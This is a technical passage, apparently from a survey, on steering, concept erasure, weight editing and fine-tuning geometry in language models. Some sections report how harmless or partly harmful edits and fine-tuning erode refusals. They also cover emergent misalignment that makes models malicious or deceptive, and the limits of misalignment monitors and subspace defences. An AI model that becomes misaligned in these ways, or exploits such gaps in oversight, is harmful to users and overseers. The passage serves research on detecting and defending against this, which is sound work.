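Wollschläger and colleagues tested this on directions related to refusal. Ablating either of two orthogonal directions made the other less present in later layers. To find independent directions, they had to optimise through the model with an added penalty on such changes. This produced pairs that barely affected each other. They also found several directions that were each independent of all the earlier ones, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect on behaviour.

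The criterion measures how strongly a direction is present, which is not quite the same as how the model uses it, and it covers only the two directions being compared. Requiring exact equality is also too strict, because ablating μ shortens the activation, and this can raise its cosine with λ even if nothing else changes. For example, removing the first coordinate of (3, 4) raises its cosine with the second axis from 0.8 to 1. In practice, the researchers look for small changes rather than exact equality.

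### Re-estimating directions after earlier edits

An editor who wants to change several behaviours together can also estimate each direction with the earlier edits already in place. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, call their version Sequential Adaptive Steering:

1. Train a linear probe for one trait on ordinary activations and use its weights as the steering vector.
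2. Steer along that vector at many random strengths and record the activations at a later layer.
3. Train a probe for the next trait on a mixture of these shifted activations and ordinary ones.
4. Repeat for the remaining traits, with all earlier edits active.

Researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

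| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Probes trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Probes trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| In sequence, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Training in sequence moved all three traits much further and damaged the text far less, but it works only at well-chosen layers (last row). The cosines between the probes also fell, and Hoppe and colleagues describe the method as orthogonalising the vectors.

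Does it remove the interference? A simplified calculation suggests that it mostly compensates for it. Suppose an earlier edit reaches the later layer as a push along d, with a random strength of variance s². The push adds s²ddᵀ to the covariance Σ of the activations but does not change the difference of means Δμ for the next trait. If the new probe is Fisher's discriminant, w = (Σ + s²ddᵀ)⁻¹Δμ, its response to the earlier push is

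w·d = (dᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) / (1 + s² dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

which approaches zero as s² grows. The new probe learns to ignore the earlier push, but the push may still change the second trait in the model's behaviour. Moreover, the first vector is the same whether or not the later probes are retrained. Steering the first trait alone must therefore have the same side effects as before.

Compensation may be enough for someone who wants a particular combination of traits. The abstract of the conference version, *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* (2026), makes a more modest claim than the earlier abstract, that retraining the probes ensures "compatibility". *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) applies the same idea to steering strengths by keeping all the edits active while training the components that set those strengths.

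### What concept erasure guarantees

Unlike steering, concept erasure provides a mathematical guarantee that no linear probe can recover a chosen concept from the edited activations. One of its original purposes was to prevent a classifier from using a person's gender.

The older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe for the concept, ablates the probe's weight direction, and repeats on what remains until probes fail. One round is rarely enough. In the earlier example of a probe that differs from the difference of means, Δμ was (1, 0) and the probe's unit weight vector was (0.8, −0.6). Ablating the probe direction leaves a difference of (0.36, 0.48) between the group averages, so a second probe can still find the concept.

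Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear probes fail exactly when every class has the same average activation. Here "fail" means that no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. They also derived the smallest edit that achieves this. For a concept with two classes, it simplifies to

h' = h − Δμ · [Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)] / [Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ]

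where m is the average activation and Σ is the covariance. The formula measures the concept along the probe direction Σ⁻¹Δμ and subtracts it along Δμ. In the same example, with m = 0, it turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.75h₂, h₂). Ablating Δμ would equalise the averages too, but it would set the first coordinate to zero, whereas LEACE fills in the best linear guess from the second. Among affine edits that erase the concept, LEACE has the smallest average squared size under every inner product, so here the editor need not choose one.

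To erase part-of-speech information from one layer of the language model BERT, iterative projection removed 360 dimensions without fully succeeding, while LEACE removed 17.

### Why erasure can still change other behaviour

The guarantee covers only what a linear probe can read at the edited layer, on the data used to fit the eraser. It does not cover non-linear readouts or what the model does next. Belrose and colleagues demonstrated the second limitation by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of several models. They refitted the eraser at each layer because edits to earlier layers change what later ones receive. The table gives LLaMA-7B's prediction loss in bits per byte of text.

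| Edit | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| Spectral attribute removal | 3.24 |
| Predicting from word frequency alone | 2.90 |

The random subspaces match LEACE only in rank, so they probably removed less of the activation, and comparing the two erasers is more informative. Spectral attribute removal, an older method, also equalises the class averages but does not adjust for correlations between features. Both methods can make part of speech unreadable to linear probes, but spectral attribute removal did about two and a half times as much damage as LEACE. By contrast, erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies reduced the accuracy of predicting a person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

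Erasing a concept is especially likely to affect behaviours correlated with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe for one concept may rely on features of another concept that tends to occur with it. In the extreme case, the first step of iterative projection damages the features the editor wanted to keep and leaves the target concept untouched.

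Better probes cannot solve this problem completely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that erasing one of two correlated concepts creates an unavoidable conflict, and illustrates it with chest X-rays. In the paper's data, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score is on average one point higher for collapsed lungs and does not otherwise depend on tubes. It will then average 0.77 points higher on images with a tube. Complete linear erasure of tubes must remove that difference, so the eraser must either destroy the linear signal for collapsed lungs or introduce an offset that makes tubes readable among patients with the same diagnosis. After applying LEACE, He, Li and colleagues could still detect tubes within each diagnosis.

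They therefore recommend erasing only the differences within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the accuracy that linear probes for collapsed lungs had lost after LEACE. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead requires the eraser to preserve the activations' covariance with a chosen task label. Both methods protect only the behaviour whose labels the editor supplies, and a model like those in Ong and colleagues' study has dozens of other behaviours that an edit might change.

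## Overlap in weight edits and fine-tuning

An editor can also make a change permanent by altering the model's weights. The simplest weight edit is closely related to steering. In each layer, the part that works on each token separately, called the MLP, ends with a matrix W. This matrix turns a vector z of intermediate values into the vector Wz that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Suppose an editor adds ΔW = usᵀ to the matrix, where u is a unit vector in activation space and s has one entry for each entry of z. The MLP's output becomes

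(W + usᵀ)z = Wz + (s·z)u

Like steering, the edit pushes the residual stream along the fixed direction u. Steering pushes with a constant strength α, while the edit pushes with strength s·z, which varies from token to token.

If w is another behaviour's readout at the same layer, the weight edit usᵀ changes its reading by (s·z)(w·u). In steering, only w·u determines whether a push disturbs the other behaviour. The effect of a weight edit also depends on s·z, so the reading doesn't change on a prompt where s·z is zero, even if u and w point the same way. An editor can therefore limit side effects through the choice of output direction u, input vector s, or both. Singular value decomposition writes any larger weight change ΔW as a sum of terms of the form usᵀ.

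### An AI-written edit that works as steering

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient-based training. The small model often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a language model directly reading and writing another network's weights.

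Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit is a special case of activation steering in which the strength depends linearly on the current activations. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through the algebra. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and took the difference of their average activations as the direction u. It then changed selected columns wⱼ of W according to

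wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

This is the update usᵀ with sⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ) for the selected columns and zero for the others.

When α = 1 and every column is selected, s·z equals −u·(Wz), so the edit removes the component along u from the MLP's output. On training problems, making this edit in layers 15 and 19 raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while using a random direction instead gave 12.5%. Astra's final version reached 55% with α = 6 on only 64 columns per layer, which reverses the sign of those columns' components along u.

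As a side effect, the edit also raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 21.0% to 62.3%. Loops had been spoiling answers to both mathematics and instruction-following prompts, which is enough to explain the gain without any overlap between the directions for the two.

Barry then chose s to separate the inputs, using a linear program to look for an s that made s·z strongly negative on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones, while keeping the entries of s small. With eight columns per layer instead of 64, the edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. Wang, Hsu and colleagues also kept u fixed and trained the vector that sets the strength, which improved on the original edit. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) separates direction from strength in the same way without changing the weights,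 and reports better results than with a fixed coefficient.

A weight edit can also reduce to ordinary steering. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients in the same Qwen model. The changes were concentrated on entries of z that hardly vary between tokens. If an edit uses only such entries, s·z is almost constant. Syed matched the accuracy of one such edit by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model.

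### Null-space editing

Methods for editing factual knowledge use the input side more systematically. They treat z as a key that identifies a subject and a relation, such as a company and the role of chief executive, and the MLP's output as the value the model retrieves. Changing a fact means changing the output for one key without changing the outputs for other keys.

AlphaEdit, a method that Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, stores keys that the edit must not disturb. Let these keys be the columns of a matrix Z₀, and let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. The matrix

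P = I − QQᵀ

removes everything in that span, so PZ₀ = 0. If the editor restricts the update to the form ΔP, for any matrix Δ, then

(W + ΔP)Z₀ = WZ₀

The edited matrix gives exactly the same output as before for every stored key, and for every weighted sum of stored keys.

The update must also write the new facts. Let Z hold their keys, R the changes that the editor wants in the outputs, and Zₚ the keys of facts edited earlier. Penalising the size of the update and its effect on earlier edits gives

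ΔW = R ZᵀP (ZZᵀP + ZₚZₚᵀP + I)⁻¹

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, derive this formula with an additional safety term.

The guarantee does not extend to other keys, as a three-dimensional example shows. Suppose the stored keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so P keeps only the third coordinate. The edit must produce a push of strength 1 for a new fact with key (0.6, 0, 0.8). Without the projection, the shortest s that does this is (0.6, 0, 0.8). With the projection, s must be (0, 0, 1.25).

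| Key | Push without projection | Push with projection |
|---|---|---|
| New fact, (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Stored, (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stored, (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Not stored, (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 1 |

The projection protects both stored keys but increases the edit's effect on the unrelated prompt's key. It rules out two coordinates, so the edit depends entirely on the third, which the unrelated prompt shares with the new fact.

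In a real model, stored keys are also only approximately protected. Thousands of keys from varied text can span the whole input space, leaving only the zero vector in the exact null space. Editing methods therefore restrict the update to directions along which the stored keys have very small components, and accept small changes to the outputs for those keys. The guarantee applies only to the edited matrix. If one token in a passage has an unprotected key, attention in later layers can carry the change at that token to other tokens.

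### Safety drift after harmless edits

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether many edits to harmless facts can change a model's response to harmful questions. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with facts from CounterFact, a standard dataset of altered factual statements. With AlphaEdit, the model gave unsafe answers to 12.3% of harmful questions after 500 edits and 21.0% after 2,000. The share fell to 17.9% after 2,500 edits, which the researchers suggest may reflect a decline in the model's general ability.

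The drift in this experiment was moderate and depended on the model and the number of edits. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 9.7% of the questions before editing and 9.6% after 1,000 harmless edits with AlphaEdit. After 3,500 edits, the model stopped working properly.

Null-space editing can still allow such drift, because keys stored from encyclopaedic text may not cover the keys that occur when a model refuses a request. SAME therefore adds keys from harmful questions that the model already answers safely. Its projector P̃ removes the directions of both sets of keys from the edit, so it should not disturb either set.

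SAME also adds a safety direction. The researchers recorded activations for harmful questions under an instruction to answer and under an instruction to refuse, and fitted a linear map T from the first set to the second. At an activation h, the safety direction is

d(h) = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖

Unlike the concept directions in earlier sections, this one depends on the activation. At the last edited layer, the method rewards updates that push along it. The closed-form solution shows how the reward works:

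ΔW = (R + (β/2)d) ZᵀP̃ (ZZᵀP̃ + ZₚZₚᵀP̃ + I)⁻¹

The method adds a small multiple of the safety direction to each fact's intended change R. The reward therefore applies to the keys of the edited facts, while the projector protects the keys of the harmful questions.

The table compares the two methods after 1,000 edits. In the second condition, a fifth of the edits teach the model to give affirmative answers to harmful questions.

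| Unsafe answers | Llama: AlphaEdit | Llama: SAME | Qwen: AlphaEdit | Qwen: SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless edits only | 14.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| One fifth harmful edits | 54.1% | 31.7% | 53.6% | 10.6% |

The reductions are largest when some of the edits are harmful, which fits the formula, since the reward then acts directly on the keys of harmful questions. With harmless edits, the reductions are only 2.0 and 0.6 percentage points, although the researchers report that SAME also stays below the other methods over longer sequences.

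The protection had little effect on editing success on CounterFact, where both methods wrote at least 96% of the new facts in these conditions. On a second dataset, SAME's edits to Qwen carried over to rephrased questions less often than AlphaEdit's, with success rates of 87.8% and 94.2% respectively after harmless edits.

### Separating toxic directions from common ones

AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a projector on the right, which restricts the inputs that trigger it. Multiplying the weight matrix by a projector on the left instead restricts the directions in which the layer can write. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, used this second approach to reduce toxic language. Their method, ProFS, replaces W with

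(I − P_toxic)W

where P_toxic projects onto an estimated toxic subspace. For a single toxic direction, this is the same operation as Astra's with α = 1 and every column selected.

The difficult part is finding a subspace that doesn't include directions the model needs for ordinary text. Uppaal and colleagues assume that the activations for a toxic sentence and its non-toxic counterpart have the form

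x⁺ = a⁺μ + toxic part + context part + noise

x⁻ = a⁻μ + context part + noise

Here μ is the average activation for non-toxic sentences, and a⁺ and a⁻ are scalars. Subtracting x⁻ from x⁺ cancels the shared context but cancels μ only if a⁺ and a⁻ are equal, so the method projects μ out of the differences. It then applies a singular value decomposition and takes the leading k directions as the toxic subspace.

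Removing μ is essential. Uppaal and colleagues found that, without this step, the first singular vector of the differences is numerically equal to μ. In one layer of GPT-2, the tokens most closely associated with μ are punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "and". An editor who skipped centring would therefore start by deleting the direction for very common words.

After centring, the first two singular vectors in that layer were associated mainly with insults and swear words, and the next two with topics such as nations and globalisation. Keeping only the first two separates most of the toxic content from those topics. The separation is imperfect because the second vector is also associated with words such as "really" and "kinda", which are informal but not toxic.

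The toxic directions are constructed to be orthogonal to μ, so the edit does not change the MLP's output along μ. Context directions are not guaranteed to be orthogonal to the estimated toxic subspace, and the edit alters any that are not.

Uppaal and colleagues also bound the error in that estimate, measured as the largest difference between the true and estimated projections. This difference equals the sine of the largest principal angle when the two subspaces have the same dimension. The error is smaller when the toxic signal is stronger relative to the noise, and generally when more sentence pairs are used.

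### Does safety occupy a separate subspace?

Several proposed defences try to preserve safety during fine-tuning (further training on a new dataset) by protecting one subspace of the weights. They need a subspace that affects safety but not useful learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters.

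The researchers started from an alignment update, the difference between a model's weights before and after it is trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They used the update's leading singular vectors to define a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on useful data (mathematics problems) or harmful data, and kept only the part of each new update that lay in that subspace.

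Ponkshe and colleagues found that updates from training on mathematics and on harmful data did not lie disproportionately in the subspace. But for both kinds of update, changes inside the subspace affected behaviour more than equally large changes in random subspaces. Accuracy improved more with the mathematics updates, and answers became more harmful with the harmful-data updates. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and have no specific connection to safety.

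A second experiment resembles the situation a defence would face, with training data made up of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 7B on this data raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 74% to 81%, but also raised the average harmfulness of its answers from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the candidate safety subspace from the update reduced both effects. It reduced accuracy faster than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so it was a worse defence.

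Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety occupies some other subspace by comparing the updates with each other. They used the same overlap score as Sharma and colleagues, but chose each rank so that the subspace captures a fixed share of the update's squared size. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. If safety had a distinct subspace, we would expect the updates from alignment and harmful training to overlap most, because they move safety in opposite directions. Instead, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In models fine-tuned specifically for safety, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

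This comparison covers only half of the geometry of a weight update. With weight matrices in their usual layout, the score compares the directions in which two updates write and ignores the inputs that trigger them. For two rank-one updates whose vectors all have length 1, the inner product of the full matrices is

⟨u₁s₁ᵀ, u₂s₂ᵀ⟩ = (u₁·u₂)(s₁·s₂)

If u₁ = u₂ but s₁ and s₂ are orthogonal, the output directions overlap completely, yet the weight updates are orthogonal and each can act on prompts that the other does not affect. The full inner product is relevant to methods such as contrastive weight steering, described in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. This method fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, subtracts one weight change from the other, and adds or removes the result.

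Ponkshe and colleagues give good evidence against filtering updates by their output directions as a defence. They did not test protection on the input side, as in AlphaEdit and SAME. That kind of protection does not require safe and useful behaviour to use different output directions.

In their final experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations instead of weights. They recorded 5,000 activations for each of three prompt sets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text. Activations from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics problems. They take this as further evidence that safety is not linearly separable.

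Two groups of activations can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmful prompts give activations (1, t) and harmless ones give (−1, t), where t varies widely. Both groups span the whole plane, so their overlap score is 1, but the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. A subspace computed from raw activations mostly captures directions in which the activations vary widely or share a large mean. It could therefore miss a safety direction with little variance, which a difference of means would find.

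### Shifts along persona vectors during fine-tuning

Another way to measure fine-tuning is by how far it moves activations along directions found beforehand. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They found difference-of-means directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a range of datasets. Some datasets displayed one of these traits directly, while others contained mistakes in areas such as medicine, code and mathematics.

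For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the activations at the last token of a set of prompts, subtracted the original model's average, and took the inner product with a persona vector v:

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before)·v

Across the fine-tuned models, the shift along a trait's vector correlated with the strength of that trait in the model's answers (0.76 to 0.97). It also correlated with the strength of other traits (0.34 to 0.86).

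The higher correlations for matching traits suggest that persona vectors capture something specific to each trait. But the ranges of correlations for matching and different traits overlap, so a shift along the sycophancy vector, for example, is not by itself good evidence that sycophancy is what changed. Different traits may correlate because their vectors overlap, so that movement along one appears as movement along another. Or a dataset full of errors may strengthen several traits at once, even if their directions are orthogonal. Correlations across fine-tuned models cannot distinguish these explanations, because each dataset changes the whole model.

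Chen, Arditi and colleagues also added persona vectors during training, which reduced the trait in the finished model. The added vector supplies the shift toward the trait that the training data would otherwise build into the weights, and the researchers remove the vector after training.

### One misalignment direction or several

Training on narrow data sometimes has broader effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical or financial advice has since produced similar effects. Researchers disagree about whether all these models have moved along the same direction.

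The best evidence for a shared direction comes from an intervention. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned with just nine rank-one adapters, each of which adds an update of the form usᵀ to the weights. They computed the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then ablated this direction in other fine-tuned versions of the model, including some trained on different datasets with larger updates. Misaligned behaviour fell sharply in those models too. This is more informative than a high cosine similarity because it shows that a direction from one model affects behaviour in another.

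The same study also found that six of the nine adapters contributed to misalignment in general, while two mainly affected answers in the domain of the training data. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* similarly found both shared and dataset-specific features in GPT-4o. One sparse-autoencoder feature, which the researchers associate with a toxic persona, was active across several misaligned models, while features related to sarcasm were more prominent after training on obviously incorrect advice.

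The results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* are also consistent with this, since persona subspaces from different domains overlapped only partly and removing the persona subspace left most of the misalignment in place.

These results are compatible if each model's shift has a shared part and a part of its own:

shiftᵢ = cm + rᵢ

Model i's shift is cm + rᵢ, where m is a unit direction shared by the models, c is the length of the shared part, and the private parts rᵢ are orthogonal to m and to one another. If each rᵢ has length r, the cosine similarity between two models' shifts is c²/(c² + r²), which is 0.5 when the shared and private parts are equally long. Researchers could correctly report either the common direction m or the differences between the models.

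There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that some kinds of misalignment have no common direction. Most of it comes from an early draft posted to an online forum, which compares six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The average direction for models trained on bad medical advice was about 100° from the average for models trained on profane or malicious answers. But the profane and malicious models came from one research group and the medical models from two others, so differences in training procedure may account for part of the angle.

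The draft's steering results also show why a large angle is poor evidence of independence. Vectors from the profane and malicious models were 57% to 64% effective in the models trained on bad advice, but vectors from the bad-advice models were only 12% to 15% effective in the profane and malicious ones. Steering with nearly orthogonal directions therefore had substantial effects one way and small effects the other, much like the one-way side effects that Ong and colleagues measured between ordinary behaviours.

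Published work suggests that training on harmful advice changes models partly along a shared direction and partly along directions that depend on the training data. It is still unclear whether models trained on profanity share that direction. A monitor that tracks only the shared direction could miss a model that changed mostly along the others, and ablating the shared direction would leave those other changes in place.

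## When the size and mix of an edit change its meaning

Angles between steering vectors, behaviour planes or the shifts that fine-tuning produces don't measure length. Predicting side effects from these angles therefore assumes that a direction keeps the same meaning at every strength and in every combination with other directions. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah calls these assumptions "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition", and they are the two claims within the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt trained steering vectors for which neither claim holds.

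### One vector for four tasks

In Hewitt's first experiment, a single direction v steers a model towards four tasks at four different strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding αᵢv steers the model towards task i and not towards the other three. One task is to answer ordinary requests, such as writing about a trip to the local shop, with text that another language model judges negative in sentiment. Hewitt chose negative sentiment because the answers tend to be slightly positive without steering.

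In the second experiment, one vector, v₁, steers towards one task and another, v₂, steers towards a second, but their sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. If their effects added, the sum would produce some mixture of the first two tasks.

Hewitt used an optimiser to find these vectors, rather than taking them from contrasting prompts. The optimiser adjusted their coordinates step by step to make the desired answers more likely, with a penalty for disturbing the model's output probabilities.

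No cosine could predict the first result, because multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves its cosine with every other vector unchanged:

cos(αv, u) = cos(v, u) for every α > 0

The same is true of whitened cosines and overlap scores. The cosines of v with a direction for each of the four tasks do not change with strength, and neither would a forecast based only on them.

In the second experiment, the cosine between v₁ and v₂ contains no information about a third task. Readouts do not help either if each behaviour is proportional to its reading, because the two vectors' effects on a reading add. Under that assumption, if neither vector alone affects the third task, their sum cannot affect it.

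Both results could still occur in a model whose readings are perfectly linear, if the model turns readings into behaviour through a threshold or a competition. Suppose a task appears only when its reading reaches 1, and the two vectors produce these readings:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| v₂ | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Each vector alone produces only its own task, and their sum produces only the third task. For the first experiment, suppose the model performs whichever task has the highest reading. If steering at strength α gives task A a reading of α and task B a reading of 2α − 3, the model performs A at α = 2 and B at α = 4. Other tasks whose readings start lower and rise faster would replace B in turn as α increases.

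Hewitt takes the experiments as evidence that models process directions in a highly non-linear way. The constructed cases show that the non-linearity could occur only in the last step, from reading to behaviour. Even then, an editor could not work out from cosines alone when the model switches from A to B. Cosines could at best show that B's reading rises twice as fast as A's, and the switching point also depends on B starting 3 lower.

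### Are trained vectors a fair test?

An optimiser with thousands of coordinates to adjust can find very unusual vectors. One could therefore reply that Hewitt's experiments show what is possible, not what is typical of directions from contrasting prompts.

Hewitt anticipates this reply and rejects it. Vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means and damage the text less. Hewitt sees no reason to call an average of activations more natural, since it is itself an odd object in a high-dimensional space, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

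Such a definition would be hard to base on behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that many different vectors steer about equally well, so successful steering cannot show which of them is the natural choice. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tried sparse-autoencoder features as the standard instead. Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into these features and checked whether the feature for the right concept was among the 20 most prominent. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of steering method and layer did significantly better than chance. This may be partly because the autoencoder has no good feature for some of the concepts.

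Leaving naturalness aside, the evidence is more reassuring for differences of means, which are commonly used as editing vectors. Ong and colleagues found that responses to moderate steering were nearly linear, but they steered along one direction at a time, so their result doesn't show how sums of directions behave. Mueller and colleagues steered two sparse-autoencoder features together and found almost no interaction.

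Directions that the model itself writes also seem fairly stable. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

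These findings cover strengths and combinations that the model ordinarily encounters, or edits that leave its text coherent. They don't conflict with Hewitt's view, which accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts and objects only to relying on it. The findings don't extend to vectors that an editor trains by gradient descent. The usual training objective doesn't require such a vector to mean the same thing at half or double strength, so the editor would have to test each strength separately.

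### Angle and length

Strength matters partly because adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is orthogonal to the unit vector s. Adding 10s puts it at 45° to s and increases its length to 14.1. Adding 30s puts it at 18° to s and increases its length to 31.6. If the activation had started with length 20, adding 10s would bring it only to 63°. The same α therefore turns some tokens' activations further than others.

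Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two changes. Their edit adds a length factor, β, to the plain rotation described earlier:

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here r is the activation's original length, v is the unit vector along the part of the activation orthogonal to s, and γ is the cosine between the edited activation and s. An editor can vary γ and β independently. The experiments covered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, two on sentiment and one each on truthfulness and toxicity. Each concept direction was a difference of means from 256 pairs of completions.

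Linear probes showed that the direction of the activation vectors encodes the concepts. Probes trained on vectors scaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. Consistent with this, changing the length during steering had little effect on the intended behaviour.

The activation's length did affect the quality of the text. At the highest strength, γ = 0.7, lengthening the activation reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. A 20% increase worked best, but it was also the largest tested, so the optimum may be higher.

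Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong concept leaves less room for other information when the activation must keep its original length. Under the formula, if the activation starts out orthogonal to s and β is 1, the rest of the activation shrinks to √(1 − γ²) of its original length, which is 71% at γ = 0.7. A second behaviour whose readout has zero cosine with s would then lose 29% of its reading, even though that cosine predicts no side effect.

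Plain addition leaves the rest of the activation alone, but the normalisation step before the next layer still shrinks it, by an amount that depends on the size of the push. Ong and colleagues used pushes of up to 6% of a typical activation's length in Gemma-3-4B and up to 80% in Qwen2.5-7B. If the push is orthogonal to the activation, normalisation would shrink everything else by 0.2% at the largest strength in Gemma-3-4B and by 22% at the largest in Qwen2.5-7B. A straight-line response is therefore less surprising in Gemma-3-4B than it would be in Qwen2.5-7B.

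Normalisation cancels β whenever a layer reads the stream, so the next layer receives the same input whether or not the editor lengthened the activation. The benefit of extra length must therefore come from how the activation combines with what later layers add, which is smaller relative to a longer activation.

### What predicts unreliable steering

Even at a fixed strength, a steering vector can work on one prompt and have no effect, or the opposite effect, on the next. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes that the outcome depends partly on where the activation lies in a plane perpendicular to a central axis, with steering succeeding in one sector and failing in another. If so, the angle between two concept directions could not by itself predict the outcome on a single prompt.

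*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for properties of the training data that predict which behaviours are hard to steer. It tested difference-of-means steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using questions with two possible answers. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs of prompts had a higher average cosine with the steering vector, and when the positive and negative examples were better separated along that vector.

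When the pairs for a behaviour show low agreement, the behaviour may really be two behaviours that share a name. Suppose half the pairs differ by (0.6, 0.8) and the other half by (0.6, −0.8). The average difference is (0.6, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with each pair's difference but matches none of them. Collecting more pairs of the same kinds would not change this.

The study concludes that steering is unreliable when a behaviour's representation is non-linear and a single direction approximates it poorly. This is plausible, but low agreement is only indirect evidence for it. In the example, each half of the data has a perfectly linear direction, and agreement is low because the two directions differ. Noise in the individual differences would also lower agreement.

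The study also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors for a behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. This makes it harder to predict side effects from angles, because two equally good vectors for one behaviour can have different cosines with the vector for another.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the slope of a straight line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the answer that displays the behaviour. Their main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

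SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

where μ is the difference of means, and tr Σ⁺ and tr Σ⁻ are the total variances of the positive and negative examples. The table gives its correlation with steerability across datasets and layers, together with those for agreement and for intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers it takes to locate a point within the cloud of differences.

| | Signal-to-noise ratio | Agreement | Intrinsic dimension |
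|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

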